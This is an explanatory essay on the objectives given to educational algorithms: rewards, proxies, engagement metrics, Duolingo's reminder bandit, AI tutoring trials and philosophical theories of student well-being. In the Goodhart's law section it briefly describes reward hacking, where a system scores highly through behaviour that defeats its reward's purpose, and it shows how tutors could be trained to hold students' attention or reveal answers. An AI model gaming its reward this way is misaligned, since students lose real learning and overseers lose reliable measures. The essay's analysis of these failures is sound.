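# Designing educational algorithms for student well-being rather than engagement or cost

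## What an educational algorithm is told to optimise

An educational algorithm is a computer program that makes or recommends decisions about a student, such as which exercise comes next, whether to send a reminder this evening, or whether to put the student on a counsellor's list. Schools and app companies run several kinds. Adaptive tutors set problems and adjust them to the student's answers. Chatbots built on language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text) explain material and ask questions in ordinary prose. Recommendation systems pick the next video or course, and reminder systems pick the message that prompts a student to return to study. Early-warning models use records such as attendance and marks to estimate who is likely to fail or drop out, so that staff can help. Scheduling programs set timetables and bus routes, and sometimes school opening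 times.

Products mix these kinds freely. For example, the tutoring agent in *Learning What to Change* (2026) also keeps a profile of each learner's mastery, confidence and misconceptions, a log of past learning events and a list of scheduled reminders.

Each of these programs has an objective, a quantity that its makers or the organisation running it want to raise or lower. A bus-routing program might minimise the number of buses, and an early-warning model might minimise the number of wrong predictions. Sometimes nobody has written the objective down. For example, a tutoring program might drill a skill until it estimates a 95% chance that the student has learned it, then move on. Its objective is in effect the number of skills that reach 95%, which doesn't measure whether the student enjoys the work or remembers it months later.

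### One step of a tutor

Reinforcement learning provides the most exact vocabulary for objectives. In this family of methods, a program tries actions, receives a score for each and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. *Reinforcement Learning for Education* (2021), a survey that grew out of a research workshop, describes its use for ordering tasks, choosing hints, quizzing students to find out what they know and testing homework-reminder emails. Many products use hand-written rules instead, but the same terms apply to them.

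In an invented example, Amira, a twelve-year-old using a maths tutoring program called Tally, adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. Tally then has to select its next step.

The *state* is what the system has on record at that moment. It doesn't include Amira's knowledge, because no program can observe knowledge directly, which the survey lists among the field's major difficulties. Tally instead uses a mastery estimate, a running estimate of the probability that she knows a given concept. Say the estimate for adding fractions was 0.60 before her answer, and Tally assumes that students who have the skill slip one time in ten, while students who lack it guess right one time in five. Out of 100 students like Amira, 6 would know the skill and still get the question wrong, and 32 would get it wrong because they don't know it. Her wrong answer therefore lowers the estimate to 6 in 38, or about 0.16. If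 Tally also allows a one-in-ten chance that a student who lacked the skill learned it from the attempt, the estimate becomes 0.24. A right answer would have raised it to 0.88. One answer changes the estimate a lot, and the result depends on assumed rates of slipping and guessing that may not fit Amira.

An *action* is anything Tally can do next, such as giving a hint, setting another exercise or praising her for trying. *IntelliCode* (2025), a tutor built on language models, can give hints at five levels, recommend items, change the review schedule and give feedback in varying detail.

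The *reward* is a number that Tally receives after each action, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. The designers build their aims into this rule. They could give a point for a correct answer, for each minute that Amira stays, or for a rise in her mastery estimate. *Toward Generalized Autonomous Agents* (2025), which proposes a general design for tutoring agents, allows rewards for improvement in performance, in engagement or in "any other desired metrics". The training procedure is the same whichever reward the designers choose.

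The *policy*, finally, is the rule by which Tally chooses an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to bring in more reward, and the usual way to write the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The value *J* of a policy π is the total reward that a tutor following π receives on average. The total adds up the reward *r* for taking action *a* in state *s* at every step *t*, with each later reward reduced by a further factor of γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. *J* is an average because students differ and the same hint does not always help.

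Gamma is part of the objective, because changing it can change what Tally does. Say Tally earns one point per correct answer. If it shows Amira the full working, she copies it and Tally earns a point now, but she gets the next two problems wrong. If it sets a simpler exercise that exposes her mistake, Tally earns nothing now, but she gets the next two right. With γ at 0.9, the simpler exercise is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 points and the full working is worth 1. With γ at 0.5, the simpler exercise is worth only 0.75, so a well-trained Tally shows her the working. Even with γ at 0.99, an exam 500 exercises away keeps less than one per cent of its weight.

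Researchers who want a tutor to teach usually put some form of learning gain (the change in what a student can do unaided, measured by tests before and after) into the reward. The recommender in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) receives the immediate gain from each item as its reward and maximises the long-run total. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes writing a reward that captures learning, transfer, engagement and efficiency together as "non-trivial", and favours having the program imitate records of effective tutoring instead, so that nobody has to write a reward. Someone still has to choose the objective, though, by deciding which past tutoring sessions count as effective.

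### Proxies and constraints

Almost every quantity in a reward function is a proxy, something measurable used in place of what matters. Minutes in the app stand in for effort, and the mastery estimate for knowledge. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, argue that tutoring systems in use typically optimise signals such as task completion, correctness and session length because real learning is hard to measure as it happens.

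An analysis of logs from two large platforms measured how often engagement came with no matching gain in mastery. On Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese e-learning site, this was the case for 26.5% of 16.2 million interactions. In data from a Chinese maths platform, the share was 3.1% of 5.1 million. The analysis used existing records and did not include a trial, and mastery was itself estimated. The eightfold difference suggests that the figure depends heavily on the product or the way of counting. Some of those interactions may also have been useful, since a student who practises something she already knows can show no gain and still forget less.

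A designer who distrusts the reward can add a constraint, a limit that the system must respect while it maximises the reward. The tutor that Olukola and Rahimi designed is rewarded only for engagement, and its constraints are what take learning into account. The tutor may offer a concept only if the student's estimated mastery of every prerequisite has reached a set threshold, so it can't offer calculus to a student who hasn't mastered algebra, however engaging she might find it. It must also keep the running totals of three quantities within set limits: exposure to material without progress, work that demands too little thought, and engagement that isn't matched by learning. Formally, the tutor maximises $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi)\le d$ for each quantity *c* and its limit *d*.

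Enough extra engagement could outweigh a bonus for learning inside the reward, but it cannot outweigh a limit. The limit can still be weak, because Olukola and Rahimi set each budget as a fraction of the cost that the same tutor incurs without constraints. How much the limit protects the student therefore depends on the fraction they choose and on how bad the unconstrained tutor was.

### The reward, the product metric and the purchase

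An engineer can design the reward well and still have little influence on what students end up using. The reward determines which policy training produces, but the company uses its own metric to decide whether to release that policy. A school then decides whether to buy or renew the product, using a criterion that may match neither the reward nor the company's metric.

The language-learning app Duolingo shows how the reward an algorithm is given can differ from the metrics used to judge it. In *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, Yancey and Settles describe the program Duolingo developed to choose among versions of its practice reminders, with the stated aim of maintaining and increasing engagement. Duolingo Research has released 200 million examples of these reminders from a 35-day period, each recording whether the user "converted" (did what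 the message asked) within two hours. According to the newsletter Normcore Tech, the measures used to judge the program's test included the total number of lessons users completed and the share of a day's users who opened the app again a given number of days later. A reminder could do well at prompting a response within two hours and badly at bringing users back days later, or the reverse, and neither result measures what users learned.

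A company can also change its metric without changing its algorithms. In a letter to shareholders, part of Duolingo's *Form 8-K/A* (2026), chief executive Luis von Ahn says the company used to raise sales per user mainly by adding small amounts of friction, such as more advertising and prompts to subscribe. He now believes this friction slowed the growth in daily users, and he puts that growth ahead of sales, at an estimated cost of more than $50 million in forgone bookings (sales to customers in the period). The goal is 100 million daily users in 2028, up from 52.7 million at the end of 2025. The letter also promises better teaching, including conversation practice for about ten times as many learners. Its table of key metrics covers users, subscribers and money, as a financial letter would in any case, so it is poor evidence of what the company measures internally.

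Suppose Tally's engineers choose an unusually good reward, the gain in each student's score on a test taken without help before and after six weeks. Training produces a new version that holds back full solutions, returns to old topics and ends the session once the student has learned the skill. The company then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a random half of its students and leaving the rest with the old one. All the figures in this example are invented.

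| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the unaided test, in points | 6 | 9 |
| Practice per student per week | 34 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Students who reach 30 minutes a week | 61% | 38% |
| Price per student for the six weeks | $12 | $12 |

If the company releases only versions that raise weekly practice time, the new version fails that test and reaches no more students, even though nothing was wrong with its reward.

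Suppose a product manager releases the new version anyway. At renewal time, the school district finds that only 38% of its licences reached 30 minutes of use a week, down from 61%, and cancels. The new version cost less per point of learning ($1.33 against $2.00) but more per hour of practice ($4.62 against $3.53), so whether it was the better buy depends on which measure the district uses. A vendor that loses a contract this way will probably add practice time to the algorithm's reward the next year.

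The outer levels can also correct a bad objective at an inner level. A district that renewed contracts based on test gains would reject a tutor trained to maximise minutes, whatever its engineers had intended. Usage figures are still useful, because students can't learn from a tutor they never open, and the figures are available every week, while test results take six weeks. Buyers also need something they can count to compare products. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) argues that any competition to promote an abstract goal must rank competitors by proxies, and that each proxy then becomes a target.

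### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audit in British universities, gave this observation, now known as Goodhart's law, its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law describes a tendency rather than a universal rule, so the useful question is when a measure fails this way and how badly. In reinforcement learning the corresponding failure is reward hacking, where a system scores highly through behaviour that defeats the purpose of the reward.

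*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes Manheim and Garrabrant's four ways a proxy can fail, and the district's 30-minute target could fail in all of them. Minutes are a noisy measure of learning, so the classes with the highest totals will include some that merely had slow laptops ("regressional"). Thirty minutes may well be better than ten, but three hours may be no better than thirty minutes ("extremal"). Keen students may both practise more and learn more, in which case raising a reluctant student's minutes would not make that student keener ("causal"). Students can also leave the tab open while they do something else ("adversarial").

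Pushing a measure further can be useless for the true goal or can damage it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the weak and strong forms of the law, and proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such large differences are not extremely rare, hard optimisation is liable to find them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the earlier simplifying assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and still finds an example of harmful over-optimisation when large discrepancies are common. These theorems are about probability distributions, so they can't establish whether minutes or test scores are safe targets for a tutor, which depends on facts about students.

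Even the good version of Tally was optimised for fractions rather than student well-being, which means how well a student's life is going, now and over time. Nine points on a test don't show whether Amira dreads the sessions or does them at eleven at night. If well-being were the aim, engineers would need a description of it precise enough to write into a reward or a constraint. The company would need a measure it could trust in an A/B test lasting a few weeks. The district would have to renew the version that did better on that measure, even in a year when students used it for fewer minutes.

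## Engagement and its relation to learning

The school district in the Tally example cancelled its contract because students had practised for fewer minutes, even though they had learned more. Companies and districts often call this practice time "engagement", but teachers use the same word for something quite different.

### Two senses of engagement

Student engagement is a student's involvement in learning, whatever product she uses. Researchers commonly divide it into three parts. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) traces this division partly to a 2004 review by Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris. Behavioural engagement is what a student visibly does, such as taking part in a lesson and finishing the task. Emotional engagement is how she feels about the work, and cognitive engagement is the effort and strategy she puts into it. A student can finish every worksheet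 while feeling bored and giving the work little thought.

Platform engagement is logged use of a product, such as minutes, sessions, return visits and streaks (unbroken runs of days with at least one lesson). Logs record some behavioural engagement, but only inside the product. They don't directly measure feeling or effort, so any conclusions about those based on logs are guesses.

A hypothetical student, Leo, has a 200-day streak in a language app. At ten to midnight he opens the easiest lesson, taps through words he has known for months and closes the app after two minutes. The log now records an active user, a completed lesson and day 201. He put in almost no thought and mostly felt worried about losing the streak. The streak may still help him, since a student who opens the app every day can easily go on to a harder lesson. But a company that counts active days will count this night the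 same as a night of real study.

Amira tells Tally that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, then closes the program to think. She realizes that 2/5 can't be right because it is less than 1/2. She draws a bar on paper, divides it into sixths and gets 5/6. Students are rarely more engaged than this, yet Tally records a wrong answer and an early exit. If Tally were rewarded for minutes of use, training would push it to prevent such exits, perhaps by offering an easy question whenever she slowed down.

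### How Duolingo raises use

Duolingo's practice reminders are a well-documented case of a system trained on platform engagement. A bandit algorithm selects them, repeatedly choosing among the same options and shifting towards those that have worked best. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler might try many machines and then put more tokens into the ones that pay. Duolingo (2020) explains on its blog that its options are pre-written reminders and its "payout" is a learner completing a lesson.

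Duolingo's engineers score each reminder only against others sent to the same type of learner, because raw completion rates also depend on who receives the reminder. A reminder that mentions a streak can go only to users who have one, and many of them would practise whatever the message. In an invented example, 40% of these users complete a lesson after the streak reminder and 39% after other reminders, while 12% of ordinary users complete one after a general reminder and 10% after the alternatives. The streak reminder has the higher raw rate, but the general one raises completion by two percentage points rather than one.

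They also found that reminders become less effective as their novelty wears off. The algorithm penalizes any reminder the user has seen recently, and the penalty fades along the same forgetting curve that Duolingo uses for vocabulary. In the paper's title, "sleeping" refers to an option that doesn't apply to a user, and "recovering" refers to one the user has just seen.

In the live test, Yancey and Settles found a 0.5% increase in daily active users (the people who use the app on a given day) and a 2% increase in the retention of new users, compared with what they call a strong baseline. The algorithm did what its designers wanted, but its reward, as Duolingo describes it, is the same for a lesson on new grammar as for Leo's two minutes. Both results count people who came back, which is evidence about habit, and habit matters for learning a language.

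Small gains in retention matter to a company because they accumulate. Suppose *n* new people start using an app each day, and a share *r* of each day's users return the next day. For simplicity, assume that anyone who misses a day never comes back. The number of daily users *A* then settles where departures equal arrivals:

$$A(1-r)=n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad A=\frac{n}{1-r}$$

With 1,000 new users a day, the app settles at 20,000 daily users if its return rate is 95%, and at 25,000 if the rate is 96%. That is a 25% increase in daily users with no increase in sign-ups, and the lessons may teach exactly what they did before.

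Duolingo (2026) reported that its daily users grew 29% year over year in the third quarter, and von Ahn again named "teaching better and user growth" as the year's priorities. Daily users reached 64.9 million, and their growth rate rose from 23% in the previous quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is DUOL Stock Surging Over 11% Overnight Today?* (2026). Duolingo also set aside $11.4 million in the quarter for a company-wide bonus that depends on daily users growing by at least 25% in the fourth quarter, according to International Business Times' *Duolingo Stock Skyrockets as Accelerating User Growth and Raised Revenue Forecast Revive* (2026).

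The bonus gives staff a financial reason to raise daily use by whatever means work. That doesn't prove Duolingo neglects teaching, since better lessons may well keep people coming back, but the two aims can conflict. *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, an account from inside the company published in IEEE Spectrum, describes frequent trade-offs between how much people learned and how engaged they were. To balance the two, Duolingo built a model called Birdbrain, which predicts how likely a given learner is to get a given exercise right. The program that assembles lessons uses this prediction to pick exercises. Someone at the company still has to decide how much learning to give up for more use.

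### The case for engagement as an objective

There is still a serious argument for optimising platform engagement, which rests on three premises. The first two come from the Tally example: students can't learn from a product they never open, and usage figures arrive long before test results. The third is that students who use a product more learn more from it. If all three are true, raising use is the quickest available way to raise learning.

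The point about non-use is the strongest part of the argument, and critics of engagement metrics sometimes pass over it too quickly. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a trial of an AI reading tutor whose provider said that students would improve with at least 30 minutes of use a week. The plan was for two 30-minute sessions, but LA School Report reported that students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and about five in another. That was too little time for even a good tutor to teach them much.

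*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a much larger trial in which students had both easy access and set time, so a lack of either could not explain the results as it might in smaller studies. The trial ran for two years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where students who are behind in maths have daily scheduled remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website of exercises and video lessons, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The remaining grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software. Khanmigo was one click away from every exercise, and Khan Academy had set it up to give hints and ask questions rather than supply answers.

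The students did practise, for about 30 minutes a week on average, but they mostly ignored the tutor. Detailed logs from the second year cover 563 students. Of these, 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message. Yet the median student messaged it on only a third of the days he or she practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. Oreopoulos and Low also sorted the messages by kind:

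| What the student sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to the tutor's own question, such as a number | 39.4% |
| A click on a ready-made prompt, such as a request to check an answer | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort message, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

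The bare answers are hard to interpret because Khanmigo asks questions. A student who types only a number may be answering what it asked or putting in as little effort as possible, and Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between the two.

Maths scores rose a little. The effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the first year, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.084 in the second, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The difference between the years could easily be chance, and results from the state's own test are still to come.

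Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. Khan founded and runs Khan Academy, though the organization had no part in designing or running the trial. The 0.14 comes from the same second-year comparison, scaled up because many students left the remedial sessions as their scores improved, so it isn't separate evidence of a bigger effect. It also doesn't measure the AI's contribution, because the chosen grades received the exercises and the tutor together. The gain per hour was close to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without any AI, and Oreopoulos and Low conclude that structured practice probably produced most of the gain.

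They also conclude that the main obstacle to AI tutoring in these schools was engagement rather than access. I think this is right, though it depends on the kind of engagement. The tutor did well on the usual product metrics, since nearly every student had tried it and practice time was about what the developer recommends. But students rarely asked about their own mistakes, and optimizing the tutor for practice time would not necessarily have led them to ask more often.

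Engagement has proved difficult to increase by design. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by itself shortly after the page loaded, but the logs show no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. In a smaller companion experiment in the same district, Chalkbeat reports, the AI popped up without prompting while students worked, and they could move on only after answering correctly. Students with the AI worked through problems more slowly but more accurately, and did slightly better on a quiz without it a week later. Oreopoulos and Low call the quiz gain small and imprecise, so it is only weak evidence that building help into the task works better than placing it alongside.

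### Measuring use that involves thinking

A company can measure use immediately, but it has to choose what to count. Niousha and colleagues tried to measure whether students act on the feedback they receive, which comes closer to measuring thought. They studied 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a submission failed a test, an AI tutor automatically sent the student written feedback. The researchers then had a language model compare each sentence of the feedback with the student's next attempt.

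The tutor's feedback received two scores, relevance and success. If feedback has four sentences and the student's changes reflect three of them, its relevance is 75%. If she applied one of those three correctly, its success is 33%. The course used one version of the tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025, with the same underlying model but different instructions. The later version first checked for likely misconceptions from a list written by instructors. Its average relevance was between 81% and 86% on the five assignments, compared with 64% to 74% for the earlier version. Its success was clearly higher than the earlier version's on the first two assignments, but slightly lower on the fourth.

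These measures are better than minutes, but a tutor could still score well on them without helping students learn. Average success was 79% when the later version gave away the answer and 53% when it didn't, probably because students copied the answer. Rewarding a tutor only for success would therefore reward it for revealing solutions.

Niousha and colleagues also did not measure learning. Different students took the course each year, so the tutor may not explain all of the difference, and a student can make the suggested change without having read the suggestion. Students were more likely to rate feedback as helpful when they acted on it, but the statistical models explained very little of the variation in ratings. A model using only the feedback's teaching quality fitted about as well as one using only students' behaviour.

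### Whether more use means more learning

Heavy users of educational software often show the largest gains, but they are a small group who chose to use it heavily and may have learned more anyway. Trials that change how much students use a product are more informative. In the reading-tutor trial, the researchers gave some students a human helper to encourage them. Oreopoulos and Low, summarising what appears to be the same trial, report that the helpers raised use without raising achievement. Students were using the tutor for only minutes a week, so the extra use may have been too little to affect achievement.

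The Khanmigo trial gives the claim some support. The estimated gain was about 0.007 standard deviations per hour of practice, with wide uncertainty. Students in the other grades were also doing maths during those sessions, so the estimate is for replacing an hour of other remedial work with Khan Academy, not for adding an hour of study.

The number of skills students master seems to matter more than the time they spend. Among students using Khan Academy, each additional skill mastered per week was associated with scores 0.015 standard deviations higher. Once the researchers accounted for skills mastered, neither minutes nor chats with Khanmigo predicted any further difference in scores. Students need time to master a skill, but this result suggests that minutes that end without mastery add little. The evidence is correlational, because nobody randomly assigned students to master more skills.

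In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) studied engagement over a fixed amount of time. They recruited 2,383 adults, mostly students, to prepare for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Participants took a 27-question test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help. The AI groups gained about 6 percentage points more than the video group, or 1.5 to 2 more correct answers. Averaged over both subjects, the AI and human tutors produced similar gains.

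In the maths sessions, AI tutors that replied faster received more messages. Students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right gained more on the test. In the verbal sessions, these links were not statistically significant. Students in those sessions wrote fewer but longer messages, so a count of messages may have missed some of their engagement. The maths links came from an exploratory analysis, and they may only reflect that quick, motivated students both write more and learn more.

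StudentBench doesn't show whether longer use helps, because every participant had one hour. It also paid participants and excluded low-effort sessions, so it mostly shows what AI tutors can do for people willing to take part. The Tennessee trial shows what happened when struggling 11- to 14-year-olds could ignore the tutor. StudentBench gave its second test straight after the session, so it doesn't show how long the gains last. Handshake AI funded the study, and its own researchers ran it.

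More use can also do harm. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. Their usage logs could have looked excellent despite the lower exam scores. A version that gave only tutor-style guidance avoided the harm.

### Learning after the app is closed

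The American Psychological Association (APA) firmly opposes treating engagement as learning. Its report of 3 September 2026, by a panel of psychologists from several specialties, reviews evidence on a wide range of learning apps and makes ten recommendations. "The real test of learning happens after the app is closed," the panel writes, as quoted by Education Week. The panel advises schools to set learning goals and judge apps by them rather than by engagement or enjoyment. It also recommends involving adults, because educational technology works best when human relationships support the learning.

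Nicole Barnes, who leads the APA's work on education, suggests that schools ask for a "show-me" moment, in which a student explains an idea or solves a new problem without the app. She argues that success inside a heavily supported product may only show that the student has learned to navigate it. She also wants schools to ask what the technology replaces, such as discussion, play, reading or sleep. Platform engagement doesn't measure what is replaced. For example, Duolingo-style metrics count Leo's two minutes at midnight but not the sleep he loses.

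Even when students are tested without the app, the results can mislead if they exclude those who never open it. Suppose a school gives an app to 100 students. Five use it as recommended and gain 10 points each, while the other 95 ignore it and gain nothing. The average gain is 10 points among users but only half a point among everyone who received the app. A company that has to improve the second figure must get students to use its product, but it gains nothing from use that doesn't help them learn. Oreopoulos and Low include everyone in this way, keeping students in their main comparison even after those students have left the remedial sessions.

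## What student well-being could mean

Testing students with the app closed, as Barnes recommends, shows what they have learned but not how well their lives are going. An engineer who wanted Tally to serve students' well-being would first have to decide what well-being is, and philosophers have argued about this since Plato without agreeing.

Philosophers roughly agree on the question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats as what is good for a person in itself rather than as a means to something else. Money doesn't qualify because it is good for what it buys, but pleasure and friendship might.

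### Feelings, ratings and mental health

Affect is a momentary feeling, such as Amira's boredom at ten past two. Well-being can describe a moment, a year or a whole life, and over the longer periods it may be a mistake to just add up the moments. Some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same total. Suppose Amira's three school terms score 1, 2 and 3, while a classmate's score 3, 2 and 1. The usual reinforcement-learning objective, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, gives later terms less weight, so Amira's year scores 5.23 and her classmate's 5.61. An engineer who adopts this formula therefore ranks the declining year higher, probably without noticing.

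Satisfaction with a product is even further from well-being. Leo could give his language app five stars while losing sleep over his streak. He is rating the app, and may never have considered how it affects the rest of his week.

Mental health is closer to well-being, but a student with no diagnosis can still be friendless and bored all day, and another can manage a long-term illness and have a life that goes well on the whole. *The conditions for connection*, an article on belonging in Irish higher education, argues that a focus on distress and demand for counselling can obscure the social and institutional conditions that produce well-being. Docherty and Biega (2022) argue in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* that clinicians can usefully, if imperfectly, establish whether someone is healthy, whereas any definition of well-being includes a judgement about how people should live.

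### What each theory would have a designer maximise

Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A designer who followed the philosopher Jeremy Bentham would add up a student's pleasant moments and subtract the unpleasant ones, weighting each mainly by its intensity and duration. The total covers the student's whole life, so a funny cartoon after each maths problem is a poor way to raise it if she fails the year.

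Bentham's sum has the odd implication that an oyster feeling only faint pleasure would have a better life than a human with eighty fulfilling years, if the oyster lived long enough. The sum would also favour an endless feed of mildly amusing videos. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this by ranking some pleasures above others in quality, but critics reply that if a pleasure is better because it is noble, something besides pleasantness matters.

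A more serious objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you wanted for the rest of your life without your knowing they were unreal. Most people who reject the machine conclude that they want more than experiences. A classroom version would be a Tally that marked all of Amira's answers right and invented classmates who admired her. Hedonists reply that evolution or social approval may have produced this intuition, whether or not it is true. They also point out that people usually get more pleasure by pursuing other things for their own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now dismiss hedonism too quickly because of this one example. The question would rarely arise in a real school, because Amira would discover the truth at her next exam.

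Desire theories equate well-being with getting what one wants. They became popular largely because economists found pleasure hard to measure and compare, but could infer people's preferences from their choices. Product teams reason similarly when they treat a click as evidence of what the user wanted.

But a product can create the desires it satisfies. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning, and severe suffering if the desire goes unmet. If every satisfied desire makes a life better, taking up the drug is a good idea. Leo's app similarly gives him a desire to protect his streak, then satisfies that desire each night.

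One remedy is to prioritize desires about one's life as a whole, such as Parfit's wish not to be an addict, or Leo's wish to speak Spanish to his grandmother. But people can only want what they know about. The encyclopedia describes an orphan raised in a monastery who is free to leave and become a cook or a gardener, but stays because he has no idea what either life would be like. Many desire theorists therefore count the desires a person would have if fully informed.

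This is a problem for teachers. On the strict version of the theory, giving a student something she doesn't want does her no good, even if she would want it if she were informed. Chemistry lessons would start to benefit a reluctant student only once she wanted what they gave her.

Objective-list theories avoid the difficulty by naming several things that are good for people whether or not they want them, commonly friendship, knowledge, health and autonomy. A designer could set a minimum for each or combine them in a weighted score, although there is no agreed set of weights. Critics often call such theories elitist because they imply that poetry improves the life of a boy who hates it. Hybrid theories try to meet this objection by counting an item only when the person also enjoys or wants it. Other philosophers put autonomy on the list, or point out that believing poetry is good for the boy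 doesn't commit anyone to forcing it on him.

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed, holds that people function well when they can satisfy three psychological needs. Autonomy is the sense of acting willingly, which a student can have even while doing assigned work if she sees the point of it. Competence is the sense of being effective at something, and relatedness is the sense of being close to other people. A designer who aimed to meet these needs would offer students real choices, assign problems they can solve with effort, and send them to classmates and teachers rather than keep them talking to a chatbot.

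Ryan and Deci's theory describes what people need in order to thrive, which isn't quite the same as describing what thriving is. It also doesn't rule out a badly designed tutor that uses constant praise, which could make a student feel competent without making her so. There are other psychological accounts too. Docherty and Biega cite a review that found 45 versions of "eudaimonic" well-being, a family of views that emphasizes living and functioning well over feeling good.

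### Students who are children

Philosophers developed most of these theories with adults in mind. Skelton (2018), in *Children and well-being*, finds simple desire theories implausible for children because their desires are too few and too shallow to cover everything that matters for their well-being. Literacy, for example, seems useful to a four-year-old even though she doesn't want to be literate. According to Skelton, philosophers who write about children agree that children's well-being is partly objective, meaning it doesn't depend only on what the child likes.

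Children's preferences still matter. One of the lists that Skelton reviews, by David Wendler, includes a child's own hopes and projects. Skelton also stresses how much children change, so a rule that suits a six-year-old may be patronizing to a fifteen-year-old. It makes sense for designers to give students' preferences more weight as they get older, especially those of undergraduates, who are adults.

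Schools also set out to change what students want. Brighouse, Ladd and colleagues, in *Educational goods and values* (2016), offer a framework for people who make decisions about education. They define educational goods as the knowledge, skills, attitudes and dispositions that can help a person, and others, to flourish. They avoid committing themselves to a full theory of flourishing. Instead they name six capacities that everyone in a modern society should have:

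- earning a living
- making independent judgements about how to live
- taking part in democracy
- treating others as moral equals
- forming healthy relationships
- finding personal fulfilment

Fulfilment requires more than satisfying the preferences students already have. Brighouse and colleagues want schools to introduce children to activities they would never have met through family or neighbours, some of which will suit them better than anything they already know. A recommender that learned a ten-year-old's tastes perfectly, and served them, would fail at this. A system judged on how well it satisfies preferences could also raise its score by teaching students to want whatever is easiest to supply.

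Hand (2020), in *Two Worries about Educational Goods*, objects that the list leaves out rationality, meaning responsiveness to reasons. The omission would matter for a chatbot, which could train a student to accept fluent answers without asking why they are true.

Preparing for adulthood is only part of what childhood is for. Aristotle thought a boy could not be happy, and that people who call him happy are congratulating him on his prospects. Skelton replies that a sick child's life can be going badly now even if she will recover and have an excellent future. Brennan, in *The Intrinsic Goods of Childhood*, complains that the mainstream view is to measure the goods of childhood by their contribution to adult life, and that school policy follows this view by aiming to produce competent workers and citizens.

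Brighouse and colleagues use the term "childhood goods" for experiences such as purposeless play, naive curiosity and freedom from care. They imagine a case where frequent testing is the best way to raise achievement and does no lasting emotional harm, but makes some children very anxious. A school might still reasonably accept lower achievement to spare them miserable days. In an article for the education magazine Kappan, the same four researchers consider a bullied girl who withdraws into her schoolwork and gets better marks, which a system that tracked only achievement would record as an improvement.

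Not everyone accepts their examples. Skelton discusses Sarah Hannan's argument that being carefree can harm children who don't understand the consequences of their actions, such as a child who neglects her studies without knowing how this could harm her. So protecting a carefree childhood can't mean hiding every consequence from the child.

### Three hard cases

Nora, aged eleven, is cheerful in her maths lessons but learns nothing, because she spends them on problems she could solve two years ago. Sam, fifteen, would much rather type, but his French program keeps giving him live conversations. For eight weeks he sleeps badly the night before each one. In July he stays with a French family, talks to everyone and is glad the program made him practise speaking. Ines, seventeen, asks a chatbot to write her essay.

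| Theory | Nora, contented | Sam, anxious and later glad | Ines, who wants the essay written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant experience | Well now, badly if ignorance makes her unhappy later | Better off if later enjoyment outweighs eight weeks of dread | Better off only if the relief outweighs any later trouble |
| Satisfied preferences | Well by her present wishes, perhaps not by informed ones | Worse off by his wishes in spring, better off by those in July | Better off by today's wish, worse off if she wants more to write well |
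| List of goods | Badly, because she is gaining no knowledge | Better off if he kept his health and friends | Worse off, because she learns less |
| Psychological needs | Badly if her competence never grows | Depends on whether he saw the point and had support | Better served by help with the next step |

A hedonist can usually reach the same conclusion about Nora as a list theorist, because a child who can't do fractions will have some unpleasant years ahead. Her case therefore supports list theories less than it seems to. The two disagree only if she will never need the maths and never miss it, since the list theorist still thinks she has lost something and the simple hedonist doesn't. On Skelton's hybrid view, children do well by finding happiness in intellectual activity, relationships and play, so Nora's lessons would fall short on this view too. Awkwardly, the view also implies that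 a stimulating relationship with a teacher does a child no good unless she is happy in it. Skelton concedes that plain lists may prove the best theories for children.

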